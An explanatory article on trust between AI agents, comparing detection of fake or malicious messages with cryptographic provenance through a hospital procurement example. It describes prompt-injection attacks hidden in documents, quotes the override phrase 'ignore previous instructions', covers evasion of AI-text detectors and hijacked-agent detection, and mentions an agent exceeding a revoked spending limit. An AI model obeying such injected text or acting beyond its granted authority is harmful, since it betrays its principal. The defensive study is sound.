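# Proving Authenticity Instead of Detecting Fakes: How AI Agents Can Trust One Another

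## Two ways to decide whether to trust another agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and takes actions, through tools or messages, for a person or organisation, called its principal. When agents with different principals exchange messages, the recipient of each message has to decide whether to act on it. The recipient can examine the message for signs that something is wrong, such as a forged document, a hidden instruction, or text that did not come from its stated source. It can also ask for evidence of where the message came from and check that evidence. The evidence is usually a cryptographic signature, a technique that has long protected web browsing and software updates.

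Agents of different companies have only recently begun to deal with one another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, and found that few organisations in mid-2026 were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Externally facing agents mostly did narrow jobs, such as extracting data from submitted documents. Companies moved sooner on payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which started in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things and shows the merchant and the bank that an agent made the purchase.

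### A quotation for infusion pumps

Suppose a hospital wants 200 infusion pumps, the devices that feed a drug into a vein at a set rate. Its purchasing agent, which can place the order itself, asks several suppliers for prices. One supplier's agent replies with a price, a delivery date, bank account details and a PDF of a test report in which an independent laboratory finds that the pumps keep within 5% of the set flow rate. The laboratory wrote the report in German, a translation company's agent translated it into English, and the supplier's agent passed on the translation.

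The hospital's agent is the relying party here, which means it must decide whether to accept what it has received. A deployer is a company that runs an agent and controls its signing keys. The deployer and the principal are often the same organisation, but a small supplier might rent its agent from a software firm. The software firm is then the deployer and holds the keys, while the supplier is the principal the agent bargains for.

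"Can we trust this quotation?" turns out to be several questions:

- Are these the bytes that the sender sent? Someone along the way could have swapped the bank account.
- Who sent them? A stranger could have written the whole message under the supplier's name.
- For whom does the sending agent act, and with what authority? It may be the supplier's real agent and still have no right to offer a 30% discount.
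- Which model produced the text? The translation company may advertise a strong model and run a cheaper one, a practice that researchers call model substitution.
- On what machine, and with what software, did the model run? An intruder could have altered the program, or read the hospital's confidential terms.
- Is the content right? The pumps may drift by 12%, whatever the PDF states.

A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, names unreliable testing firms on its page *Notifications on Data Integrity*. One is Mid-Link Technology Testing, a Chinese laboratory that in several instances copied the results of another study or created false or invalid data. Mid-Link could have put a genuine signature on every report, and that data would still have been unreliable. The FDA rejects all study data from the facility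 until the firm deals with the problem. RAPS (2025) reported that the agency had already warned of a growing trend of fraudulent and unreliable laboratory data in applications to sell devices.

Even without an attacker, a text can lose facts gradually as honest parties rewrite it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered factual questions about the original article, and its share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth version. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and a change of style alters a text more than a careful translation does, so we can infer little about the pump report from these figures.

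In some fields, correctness is nearly all that matters. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of AI-written reports about software flaws, argues that a human analyst under time pressure can produce an equally empty report, and that an analysis that passes formal verification is useful whatever its origin. But the recipient of a bug report can try to reproduce the bug. A hospital cannot rerun a laboratory's flow tests for every quotation it receives, so it relies on knowing which laboratory ran them and who is accountable for the result.

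Content can also contain hidden instructions that an agent follows when it reads them, an attack called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a CV with a hidden instruction for the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate for interview. The pump report could carry a similar instruction, in white text on a white page, for any purchasing agent to ignore the other bids. The attack works because the model receives the hospital's instructions and the supplier's PDF as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and nothing in its design firmly separates commands from data. Databases once had a comparable weakness, which programmers fixed by writing queries in a form that never lets data run as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever have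 such a complete fix.

An injected instruction does not always succeed. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) separates whether the input contains an injection from whether the attack succeeds, which requires the model to follow the injected instruction instead of the user's task. A detector trained to find injections may provide no information about whether the attack succeeded.

### Looking for faults, asking for evidence

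Negative detection means judging an output by looking for signs that it is fake, malicious or from the wrong source. Positive provenance means judging it by verifiable evidence of its origin and history. The hospital would look at different things depending on which method it used to judge the quotation.

| Question | Negative detection looks for | Positive provenance asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the bytes that the sender sent? | Traces of editing, such as an odd font in the bank details | A signature over the exact file |
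| Who sent them? | A style or address unlike the supplier's earlier messages | A signature that matches a key known to be the supplier's |
| For whom, and with what authority? | Terms far from the supplier's usual ones | The supplier's signed statement of what its agent may offer |
| Which model produced the text? | Habits of wording that do not fit the advertised model | Evidence that ties the answer to particular model weights |
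| On what machine and software? | Strange delays or behaviour | A report, signed by the hardware, of the code it loaded |
| Is the content right? | Implausible figures, contradictions, hidden instructions | No direct proof; at most the signature of a laboratory that stands behind the figures |

Checking whether a machine wrote a text can be useful to a teacher reading an essay, but not to the hospital, which already knows that machines wrote the quotation and the translation. Detection between agents has to target something narrower, such as the wrong machine or a malicious purpose.

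Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, says detection is hard in general because a detector must infer an unrecorded history from a finished text, and different histories can produce the same words. A signed record gives the verifier something besides the text to check, though Schnell adds that a valid signature does not establish that the recorded history is true or complete.

Images raise the same difficulty. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) argues that content alone cannot settle authenticity, because a more capable generator might reproduce an authentic picture exactly. But it also argues that detection after the fact is the only defence left against generators whose makers do not cooperate. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) keeps detectors as an additional defence, since malicious content from open-source models will carry no marks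 of origin. Detection needs nothing from the sender, while provenance requires the sender, or somebody earlier in the chain, to have prepared the evidence beforehand.

Evidence of origin can concern the agent or its output. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, distinguishes the origin of an agent (its model, training data and deployer) from the origin of a given document. According to the survey, even a full account of an agent's origin cannot prove why the agent acts as it does.

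### The cryptography behind a proof

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, returns 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of the bank account number gives a completely different one. A sound hash function also makes it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash. If the hospital already has the correct hash of the test report, its agent can hash the PDF it received and compare the two. A hash sent with the file does not protect against tampering, because anyone who swaps the file can compute a new hash and swap that too.

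A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The supplier keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. NIST's *digital signature* entry, in the glossary of the American standards institute, includes a definition of a signature as the result of two functions in a row: a hash function, then a signature function. Write *m* for the quotation and H for the hash function. The supplier's agent computes

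signature = Sign(private key, H(*m*))

and sends it with *m*. The purchasing agent takes the message *m′* that actually arrived and runs

Verify(public key, H(*m′*), signature).

Unless someone has broken the scheme, the check succeeds only if *m′* is identical to *m* and the signer held the private key. A successful check therefore shows that the bytes are unchanged and gives strong but incomplete evidence of who sent them. It also makes it hard for the supplier to deny the quotation later, a property called non-repudiation. Signing does not hide the message, so anyone who intercepts it can read it.

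As Reid and colleagues say of activity logs, a signature proves only that the signer committed to the accuracy of the record, not that the action it describes happened. The laboratory's signature also covers only the German file, so it fails on the English translation, which consists of different bytes. The translation company can sign its own version and include the hash of the German original. The hospital can then check which document the translator claims to have started from, but not whether the translation is faithful. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues expect this problem to be general, because agents constantly summarise and merge what they receive.

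Verification also depends on having the right public key. An impostor will pass every check if the hospital accepts the impostor's key as the supplier's. Certificates address this problem. A certificate, in NIST's definitions, contains an owner's identity and public key, and a trusted party called a certification authority signs it. The purchasing agent checks the authority's signature on the certificate, then the supplier's signature on the quotation. The hospital must get the authority's own public key some other way, normally from a list of trusted issuers that its staff or software vendor installed in advance. A careless or dishonest issuer on that list could certify an impostor's key as the supplier's, and the impostor's quotation would then pass both checks.

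The same construction can carry a credential, which is a statement signed by an issuer about an agent or its owner. For example, a credential might say that this agent may quote prices for the supplier, with discounts up to 10%, until the end of June. Delegation means passing limited authority in this way from a principal to an agent, or from one agent to the next. Reid and colleagues would call the resulting trust mediated, because a third party vouches for the stranger. They reserve "trust by provenance" for direct knowledge of the other side, a narrower meaning than the one used here. Websites can get free certificates automatically from an authority called Let's Encrypt, but Reid and colleagues write that no widely trusted issuer exists for agents.

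A copied signature is still valid, so an attacker could record last month's signed quotation and resend it after prices have changed, and it would pass the check. This is a replay attack, an old attack on communication to which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues think agent protocols may also be susceptible. The usual defence is a nonce, a random number used only once. The purchasing agent puts a new nonce in its request, the supplier's agent includes it in what it signs, and the purchasing agent rejects any reply without that nonce. Since nobody could have predicted the number, the signature must be newer than the request. This works only for live exchanges. The laboratory signed its report months ago, before anyone had asked for it, so the hospital has to rely on the report's date and period of validity.

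Finally, a key or permission can stop being trustworthy before it expires, for example because a thief copies the key or the supplier withdraws an agent. Revocation is the issuer's announcement that a credential is no longer valid, and it protects only those who check for it. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical procurement agent with authority to spend $20,000. Partway through a negotiation that lasts several days, its principal lowers the limit to $10,000 in the company's access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder warned against relying on remembered permissions in a 1975 tutorial on computer protection. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the relevant page in *Principles*, for a security course. Checking every time is harder between companies, where no central provider stays in contact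 with everyone who might rely on a credential. Many decentralised systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for an agent that runs for months.

### What each approach has to define in advance

Let B be the set of messages that the hospital would regret acting on. A detector marks some set D as suspicious, and the hospital acts on everything else. The detector can miss bad messages or flag honest ones, and only testing can show how often it does each. To cover B well, its designers must anticipate what bad messages look like, while attackers search for whatever the designers missed. For example, a detector might filter for the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but David C warns that there are infinitely many ways to rephrase such an attack.

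With provenance, the hospital instead defines a set P of acceptable messages, such as those with a fresh nonce and a valid signature from an approved supplier, and acts only on these. It does not have to anticipate the attack. Mistakes now occur because P includes some bad messages, such as a falsified test report with the laboratory's real signature, and excludes some honest ones.

Saltzer and Schroeder described this contrast as permission versus exclusion, and credited E. Glaser with the idea, in 1965, of preferring permission. They argued that mistakes are easier to notice in a mechanism that grants permission, because they tend to shut out legitimate users, who soon complain, while a mistake in a mechanism that excludes tends to let somebody in, which normal use may never reveal. On the same page, excerpted by Levchenko, they recommend that protection depend on secret keys rather than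 on the attacker's ignorance of the design. Signature schemes fit that advice, since everyone may know the algorithm. Detectors often fit it less well, because an attacker who can study a filter can rewrite a message until it passes.

But Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about access to a shared computer, whose administrator could give every legitimate user a permission. No one can do that for every company that might sell pumps. The hospital can't distinguish a small manufacturer with excellent pumps and no certificate from an impostor without one. How much a missing certificate should count against a sender depends on how many honest senders sign their messages. The argument about complaints is also weaker here. A user locked out of a computer complains to the administrator, but a supplier whose quotation goes unread may sell its pumps to someone else, and the hospital never learns of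 the mistake.

Instead of refusing an unsigned quotation, the hospital could limit what its purchasing agent does with it. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a language model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the agent could read the quotation, run detectors over it and show it to a buyer, but it could not place an order based on it. The hospital would still have to establish which party the information came from to apply the rule.

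## Detecting bad or fake outputs

A detector usually turns a text into a score, then classifies the text by comparing the score with a threshold.

### From a text to a verdict

Binoculars, an open-source detector of AI text, bases its score on perplexity, which is low when a language model gives high probability to each successive word in a text. Machine text tends to have low perplexity because a model produced it by picking likely words. But an unusual topic raises perplexity whoever the writer is, so Binoculars compares the text's perplexity with a baseline that it calculates from two closely related models. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (Shportko and Verbitsky, 2026) reports a median score of around 1.0 for human text. Binoculars labels anything below 0.901 as machine-written.

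Other detectors, such as the commercial neural network Pangram, learn from labelled examples. General-purpose models can also detect AI text without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a document and asked them to estimate the share written by AI, from 0 to 1. They classified the document as AI-generated if the estimate was 0.5 or more.

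Filters for malicious instructions work the same way. A small classifier or a larger model scores each incoming document for signs of prompt injection, and the agent's software blocks any document that scores above a threshold. Some detectors score the agent's own actions instead, to catch an agent that an attacker has already hijacked.

The threshold determines how often the detector makes each kind of error. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases it wrongly flags, and its power is the share of bad cases it catches. Adjusting the threshold to improve one worsens the other. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief on research by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago, therefore suggests that whoever sets a detection policy should choose the threshold based on which error they can better tolerate.

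To compare detectors without picking a threshold, researchers plot power against false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

### A mathematical limit from 2023

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on the AUROC of any detector, including ones that nobody has invented yet. In the form that the survey *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) gives, it is

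AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text. For any set of possible texts, a machine text and a human text each have some probability of belonging to it, and TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if humans and machines write every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

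The texts that a detector flags at a given threshold are one such collection, so at a false-alarm rate of *x*, its power is at most *x* + TV, or 1 if that is smaller. The area under this curve of maximum power is the bound on AUROC. If TV = 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts. For plagiarism cases, Sadasivan and colleagues suggested power above 90% with under 1% false alarms, which requires a TV of at least 0.89.

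The bound does not show that TV is small. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models improved, and found that it did for the GPT-2 family and for a toy data set, though they acknowledged that the true TV of real text is extremely hard to estimate. We can also use the inequality to infer a minimum TV from a detector's performance. In late 2026, Desai and colleagues tested detectors that caught 97% of fully machine-written texts with almost no false alarms, which is possible only if TV was about 0.97 or more for the texts in their test. Differences in topic or format between the human and machine samples could account for part of that TV. Still, ordinary AI text has not become as hard to detect as the pessimistic reading of the theorem suggests.

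The bound also does not rule out better detection with more text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that TV between sets of samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sets grow, provided TV for a single sample is above zero. If one coin lands heads 60% of the time and another 40%, the TV between them is 0.2 for a single toss but about 0.96 for a hundred tosses. A hospital could in principle pool a supplier's messages over a year, although this would not help with the first quotation from a new supplier. Watermarks, which a later section covers, are designed to raise TV.

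The theorem holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to honest and fraudulent messages. Suppose an attacker copies a supplier's real quotation and changes only the bank account number. If the hospital has no record of the right number, the fraudulent message looks just like an honest one, TV is close to zero, and no detector that sees only the text can do much better than guessing. If the supplier had signed the original quotation, checking the signature would reveal the change.

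### How well AI-text detectors perform

The strongest published figures for a detector come from the company that sells it. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai et al., 2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 0.0041%, or about one human document in 24,000, and a miss rate of 0.34%. It also reports an AUROC of 0.9916, which presumably comes from different texts, because a detector with those error rates must have an AUROC of at least 0.996. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, the error rates come from the company's own benchmarks. Pangram charges $0.05 per 100 words.

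Outside tests broadly support the low false-alarm rate. Desai and colleagues ran the newer Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 human-written English texts, and it flagged none. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given only a prompt, flagged one. Each caught 97% of fully AI-written text. This study isn't entirely independent either, since Bradley Emi of Pangram Labs co-wrote both it and Pangram's report. BFI also describes near-zero error rates for Pangram in 2025, while open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text.

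Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors, Pangram (its previous generation), GPTZero and Originality.ai. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 passages that well-known writers had published before 2022, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught at least 99% of the AI text generated from a simple prompt. But when a model imitated an author's style from five sample passages, the detectors missed 10–18% of its texts, and 24–29% in scientific writing.

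Rewriting is the other common way to evade a detector, and it hurts some detectors much more than others. Shportko and Verbitsky put 201 AI texts through one commercial rewriting tool and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines power with the share of flags that are correct. Binoculars fell from 0.75 to 0.55, and their best combination of methods fell from 0.81 to 0.67. A single tool is a narrow test, and the work dates from early 2025, though the paper was posted in May 2026. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) found that rewriting can even help a detector. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance, at separating human passages from AI-styled versions of them. After a rewriting tool tried to make the AI text look human, Binoculars and a similar detector rose to 0.65–0.69. The same tool lowered the AUROC of a detector called Jev from 0.94 to 0.86. Pangram says in The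 Decoder that it still catches nearly 99% of text from 13 such tools.

*PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025), a benchmark of 11 detectors, found that detecting paraphrased text depends on who wrote the original. Detectors that exceed 90% accuracy on direct AI output still did fairly well when a model had paraphrased another model's text, but failed when a model had paraphrased a human's. The paraphrases of human text stayed much closer in meaning to the originals than to text that a model had composed itself. Many of the benchmark's samples are single sentences, which give any detector little text to analyze. The hospital's pump report still resembles the case where detectors failed, because a laboratory wrote the German original and a machine wrote the English version.

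The best figures may not apply to much of what agents send each other. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations as out of scope and warns of errors when software extracts text from a PDF. *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, adds that Pangram 4 excludes texts under 50 words, code, technical manuals and templated writing. A quotation is often short and templated, and the test report is a translated PDF.

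A detector may also learn patterns specific to its training data rather than general signs of machine writing. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 30 measurable features of language, such as variety of vocabulary. The classifiers reached an F1 of 0.97 on one benchmark but did much worse on unfamiliar subjects and models, and the most important features differed between data sets. These classifiers were simpler than Pangram's, so the result is more a warning about benchmarks than a measure of the best products.

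### Who gets wrongly flagged

Detectors wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. After they controlled for features such as length, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for posts from the autistic forums, and 50% higher when they cut every post to 300 words. The gap is small in absolute terms, forum membership only roughly indicates who is autistic, and the detector is very old. Chambers and Kelley also cite Liang and colleagues, who found that several detectors were more likely to flag non-native writers of English.

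Newer products may have reduced this bias. Pangram says that version 3.3, from May 2026, wrongly flags non-native writers less often, but wrongly flags human text that has gone through Google Translate slightly more often. A small foreign manufacturer that writes its own quotations and translates them automatically could lose orders if a buyer's filter wrongly flags them.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

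Suppose a million messages reach a company's agents and 0.1% of them are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones will catch 950 of the 1,000 attacks and miss 50. It will also flag 9,990 of the 999,000 honest messages. Only about 9% of its 10,940 alarms will be real, because honest messages are so much more common that even a 1% error rate on them produces far more alarms than the attacks do.

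With the same power, the outcome depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million messages | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49% |
| 0.0041%, as Pangram reports for AI text | 41 | 96% |

So detection can still work when attacks are rare, but only if the false-alarm rate is very low. The best AI-text detectors seem to achieve such a rate on suitable text, but filters for malicious behaviour mostly do not. A detector's AUROC does not reflect this problem, because it does not change with the share of attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879. With its threshold set to catch about 80% of attacks, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. If 0.1% of cases were attacks, only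 0.4% of its alerts would be real.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured how often injection filters flag harmless output from the tools that agents use, such as a password confirmation. Rates ranged from 0% to over 90%. One filter, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of tool outputs on one agent benchmark and 67% on another, so testing it only on emails would not have revealed the problem. On the first benchmark, it would have stopped 69% of tasks. False alarms compound because an agent reads many messages during a task. If each of three messages has an independent 30% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 66%.

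Some filters in that study, including two versions of Prompt Guard, almost never raised a false alarm, but a filter can achieve this by rarely flagging anything. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) found that two Prompt Guard variants missed more than 90% of attacks at their default thresholds. With every method's threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, none caught more than 12.5% of attacks. The paper built its test from several existing benchmarks and warns against treating the results as a universal ranking. Still, they suggest that the 95% in the worked example is generous for current filters on unfamiliar attacks.

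Detectors are also unreliable on long documents. In *LongPIBench* (2026), which used synthetic paper reviews and job applications, several detectors flagged every document, harmless or not, and others flagged none. PIShield did better, with no false alarms, but it missed 34% of injections in the reviews and 45% in the applications. A purchasing agent faces the same kind of task when it reads a forty-page test report.

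### What detection still offers

Detection needs nothing from the sender, so it works even on old documents and on text from people who would refuse to sign it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) used detectors to study 5.1 million web pages collected between 2019 and 2026, and estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026. Signatures could not have produced that estimate, because almost nobody had signed the pages. The researchers could also correct their total for the detectors' known error rates, but a hospital can't do the same when judging a single quotation.

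Detection can also catch bad content in a message with a valid signature. If an attacker hijacks a supplier's real agent, its messages can still be validly signed, but a filter can notice a suspicious instruction in them. Screening can be fairly cheap. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents for AI text at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram.

The hospital can get more from a mediocre detector by using it selectively. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends concentrating checks on high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. It calculates that if 1% of interactions are attacks, a defence that stops 90% of them and wrongly interrupts 1% of honest interactions is right in 47.6% of its interventions. The hospital can also tolerate more false alarms when they cause little disruption. A phone call before a large payment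 to a new account takes a few minutes, so the hospital could accept one false alarm for every real one, or many more. Automatically rejecting suppliers with that many false alarms would be much harder to justify.

### Why "written by AI" is the wrong test between agents

A flag is useful only if bad messages trigger it more often than honest ones do. In the language of probability, the odds that a flagged message is malicious are

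prior odds × P(flag | malicious) / P(flag | honest).

If AI agents wrote all of the same million messages, a detector that catches 97% of AI text would flag 970 of the 1,000 malicious messages and 969,030 of the 999,000 honest ones. Malicious messages would make up 0.1% of those flagged, the same share as before the test, so the hospital would learn nothing from a flag about whether a message was malicious. If it rejected flagged messages, it would lose nearly all its suppliers, while a fraudster who typed a fake quotation by hand would get through.

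The verdict is also too coarse for documents with several authors. Desai and colleagues separate a text's ideas (what its author decided to say) from its prose. By their definitions, a faithful machine translation of a human report has human ideas and AI prose. The hospital wants to know whether the laboratory ran the tests and whether the translation kept the 5% figure. Knowing whether a person or a machine produced the ideas or the prose doesn't answer either question, because both can report flow measurements accurately or make them up.

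*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging AI agents that produce knowledge by their demonstrated competence, their conduct, and whether others can check and refute their claims. Technical records of provenance would support these judgments. Under these criteria, AI origin is not a fault in itself, so a supplier's agent with a long record of accurate quotes deserves more trust than a careless salesperson.

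Knowing that AI wrote a message is useful when an honest message would have come from a human. If the hospital requires the laboratory's engineer to describe a failed test personally, machine-written prose suggests that the engineer may not have written the description. Even then, it is weak evidence of fabrication, since many people use AI to write up work they really did. For the quotation, the hospital would do better to check for hidden instructions and bank details that differ from those it has paid before.

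## Signing outputs and handovers between agents

If the supplier signs its quotation, the hospital does not have to compare the bank details with old invoices to check whether someone changed them in transit. The test report is harder to verify because a second company translated it, and the hospital needs evidence that the supplier gave that company the job. Liu and Yu (2026) built a prototype that produces both kinds of evidence and describe it in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*. The prototype uses standard cryptography, and most of their work concerns who has to sign what.

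### Making and checking an output record

Suppose the supplier's agent has just finished the quotation. In Liu and Yu's design, the deployer's software around the agent, called the runtime, takes these steps:

1. It fixes the exact bytes of the output, such as the finished PDF file.
2. It hashes those bytes with SHA-256.
3. It puts the hash in a record, with the deployer's name, identifiers for the agent, the times of creation and expiry, and a random 128-bit nonce. If another agent ordered the work, the record also refers to that agent's record, called its parent.
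4. It writes the record out in a fixed format and signs it with the deployer's private key.
5. It sends the output, the record and the signature, along with an identifier for the matching public key.

The hospital's agent looks up the deployer in its list of accepted keys, then confirms that the key identifier matches and that the key is not on its revocation list. It verifies the signature and the dates, then hashes the received file and compares the result with the hash in the record.

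The supplier's runtime picks the nonce here, whereas in a live exchange the hospital picks it and expects it back. The hospital therefore has to remember every nonce it has accepted and reject repeats, at least until the record expires. Recipients in the prototype do not share their lists of accepted nonces, so a copied quotation would still pass the check at another hospital. The supplier can guard against that by naming the customer in the quotation.

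Signing each message separately also doesn't show that every message arrived. If the supplier makes an offer and then withdraws it, an attacker could block the withdrawal, and the offer would still verify. Numbering the messages would reveal that one was missing. The prototype has no session or sequence numbers, and Liu and Yu write that a deployment would need them before it could claim to detect reordering.

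### Why the language model should not hold the key

In Liu and Yu's design, the agent neither holds the private key nor fills in any signed field. If the key were in the context of a model that reads strangers' documents, a prompt injection in a PDF could get the model to repeat it. A model that filled in the record could also enter a false date or another company's name.

An injection can still make the supplier's agent write a bad quotation, and the runtime will sign it. But the attacker can't take the key and keep signing quotations after the supplier notices the problem and stops the agent. The hospital also has evidence of which deployer released the bad quotation, which helps in an investigation.

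### Why reformatting breaks a signature

Agents often exchange data as JSON, a text format of named fields. These two lines mean the same thing:

`{"price": 2400, "currency": "EUR"}`

`{"currency":"EUR","price":2400}`

Two copies of a quotation can have the same content but different bytes, in which case a signature over one fails on the other. Ordinary software often causes this, for example when a database reorders the fields or a document system saves a PDF again with different compression. Signature checks can therefore raise false alarms, as fake detectors do. The hospital's agent can't tell from a failed check whether someone tampered with the quotation or only reformatted it.

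One remedy is to send the original bytes along with any reformatted copy. Another is canonicalisation, in which both sides convert the data to the same standard form before hashing it, so that differences in spacing and field order don't change the hash. RFC 8785 specifies how to do this for JSON.

Both sides must use exactly the same rules to turn a record into bytes. Liu and Yu's prototype sorts the fields, removes spaces and replaces non-English letters with codes. Its output is consistent, but it does not fully implement RFC 8785, which leaves such letters as they are. A record from a supplier called Müller would therefore have different bytes under RFC 8785, and a hospital that followed the standard would reject the record even though it was authentic.

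Even with canonicalisation, the original signature will not verify a translation, so the translator still has to sign a new record and link it to the old one.

### Three ways to link the records

Suppose the supplier's agent orders the translation, and the translation company's agent then asks a proofreading firm's agent to check it. The hospital receives a record from each company. If each had signed only its own details, someone could remove the translation company's record and present the proofreading firm as the supplier's direct contractor, and both remaining signatures would still verify. The hospital might then blame the wrong firm for a serious mistranslation.

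The software tool in-toto addresses a similar problem by checking the steps of a build against a plan that developers fixed in advance. Agents may choose their helpers mid-task, so there may be no plan to check against. Liu and Yu compare three ways of building the evidence as the work proceeds.

In a **signed linked list**, each record contains a hash of its parent's record:

prev_hash = SHA256(parent record).

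The company that accepts the job, called the child, signs a record that contains the hash of the previous record. If someone removes the translator's record, the hash in the proofreader's record no longer matches the record before it. Editing an earlier record also causes a mismatch.

A **Merkle chain** replaces that hash with one that covers all the records so far. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. For four records with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄,

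root = H(H(*h*₁, *h*₂), H(*h*₃, *h*₄)).

To prove that the third record belongs to the chain, a company has to supply only that record, *h*₄ and H(*h*₁, *h*₂). For a thousand records, about ten hashes are enough. This is useful for checking one record out of many, but it doesn't help the hospital, which wants to check the whole chain.

In a **co-signed graph**, which Liu and Yu call a signed DAG, both companies sign every link between them. Let *v*_A be the supplier's record and *v*_B the translator's record with its list of link signatures left blank. Both companies sign

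τ = (protocol label, SHA256(*v*_A), *v*_B).

The supplier's signature shows that it authorised this link, and the translator's shows that it accepted the job. The label prevents anyone from reusing the signatures in a different protocol. Because *v*_B includes the hash of the translation, the supplier can sign only once the translation exists. The translator then signs the completed record. Links between two agents of the same company need only that company's signature.

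In all three designs, each record also states how many records the chain should contain up to that point. If the proofreader's record gives a depth of three but only two records arrive, the hospital rejects the chain.

### What a thief can do with the translator's key

The three designs protect equally well against these edits as long as every key stays secret. But suppose a thief steals the translation company's private key and wants the hospital to accept a false English report that gives a pump's drift as 4% instead of 12%.

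The supplier sends its signed record to every prospective buyer, so the thief can easily get a copy. With a linked list, the thief hashes the supplier's record, puts that hash and the hash of the false PDF into a new record, and signs it with the stolen key. The hospital finds a correct link and a valid signature from a translator it recognises. The design does not require the supplier to approve the link. With a Merkle chain, the thief computes a new root over the supplier's record and the false one, signs it, and also succeeds.

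With a co-signed graph, the thief needs the supplier's signature on a statement that includes the hash of the false PDF. A signature from an earlier, genuine job covers the hash of a different file, so the hospital rejects a report that reuses it. Liu and Yu prove that a thief with only the child's key can always forge the link in a linked list or Merkle chain, but has a negligible chance of doing so in a co-signed graph if the signature scheme and hash function are sound.

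| Stolen key | What the thief attempts | Linked list | Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator's | Attach a false report to the supplier's record | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Translator's | Rewrite a run of records within the translation company | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Supplier's | Change the supplier's record after the translator has linked to it | Fails | Fails | Fails |
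| Both | Forge a link between the two companies | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The second signature protects the hospital from outsiders who misuse the supplier's name, but not from a supplier and a translator who collude. A dishonest supplier already has its own key, so it needs only the translator's cooperation.

Security also depends on what the supplier's runtime checks before it signs. If it approves every request automatically, the thief can send it the false record and get a genuine signature. Liu and Yu's proof doesn't cover this case, because it counts a link as forged only if the parent never signed it. The supplier should at least confirm that it ordered this translation, and it may want to compare the two reports before signing the English one.

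The supplier must also be online when its signature is needed. If its runtime refuses to sign or does not answer in time, the delegation fails. Liu and Yu suggest using linked lists within a company, where a second signature from the same key adds little, and queueing requests that need another company's signature.

### What the evidence costs

On a laptop, Liu and Yu's software took an average of 24.3 microseconds to check the links of a linked list, 72.7 for a Merkle chain and 499.2 for a co-signed graph. They call these times "per hop" in their abstract, but in the evaluation they describe them as the time to check a chain of depth five. The times exclude checking each record's own signature and output hash.

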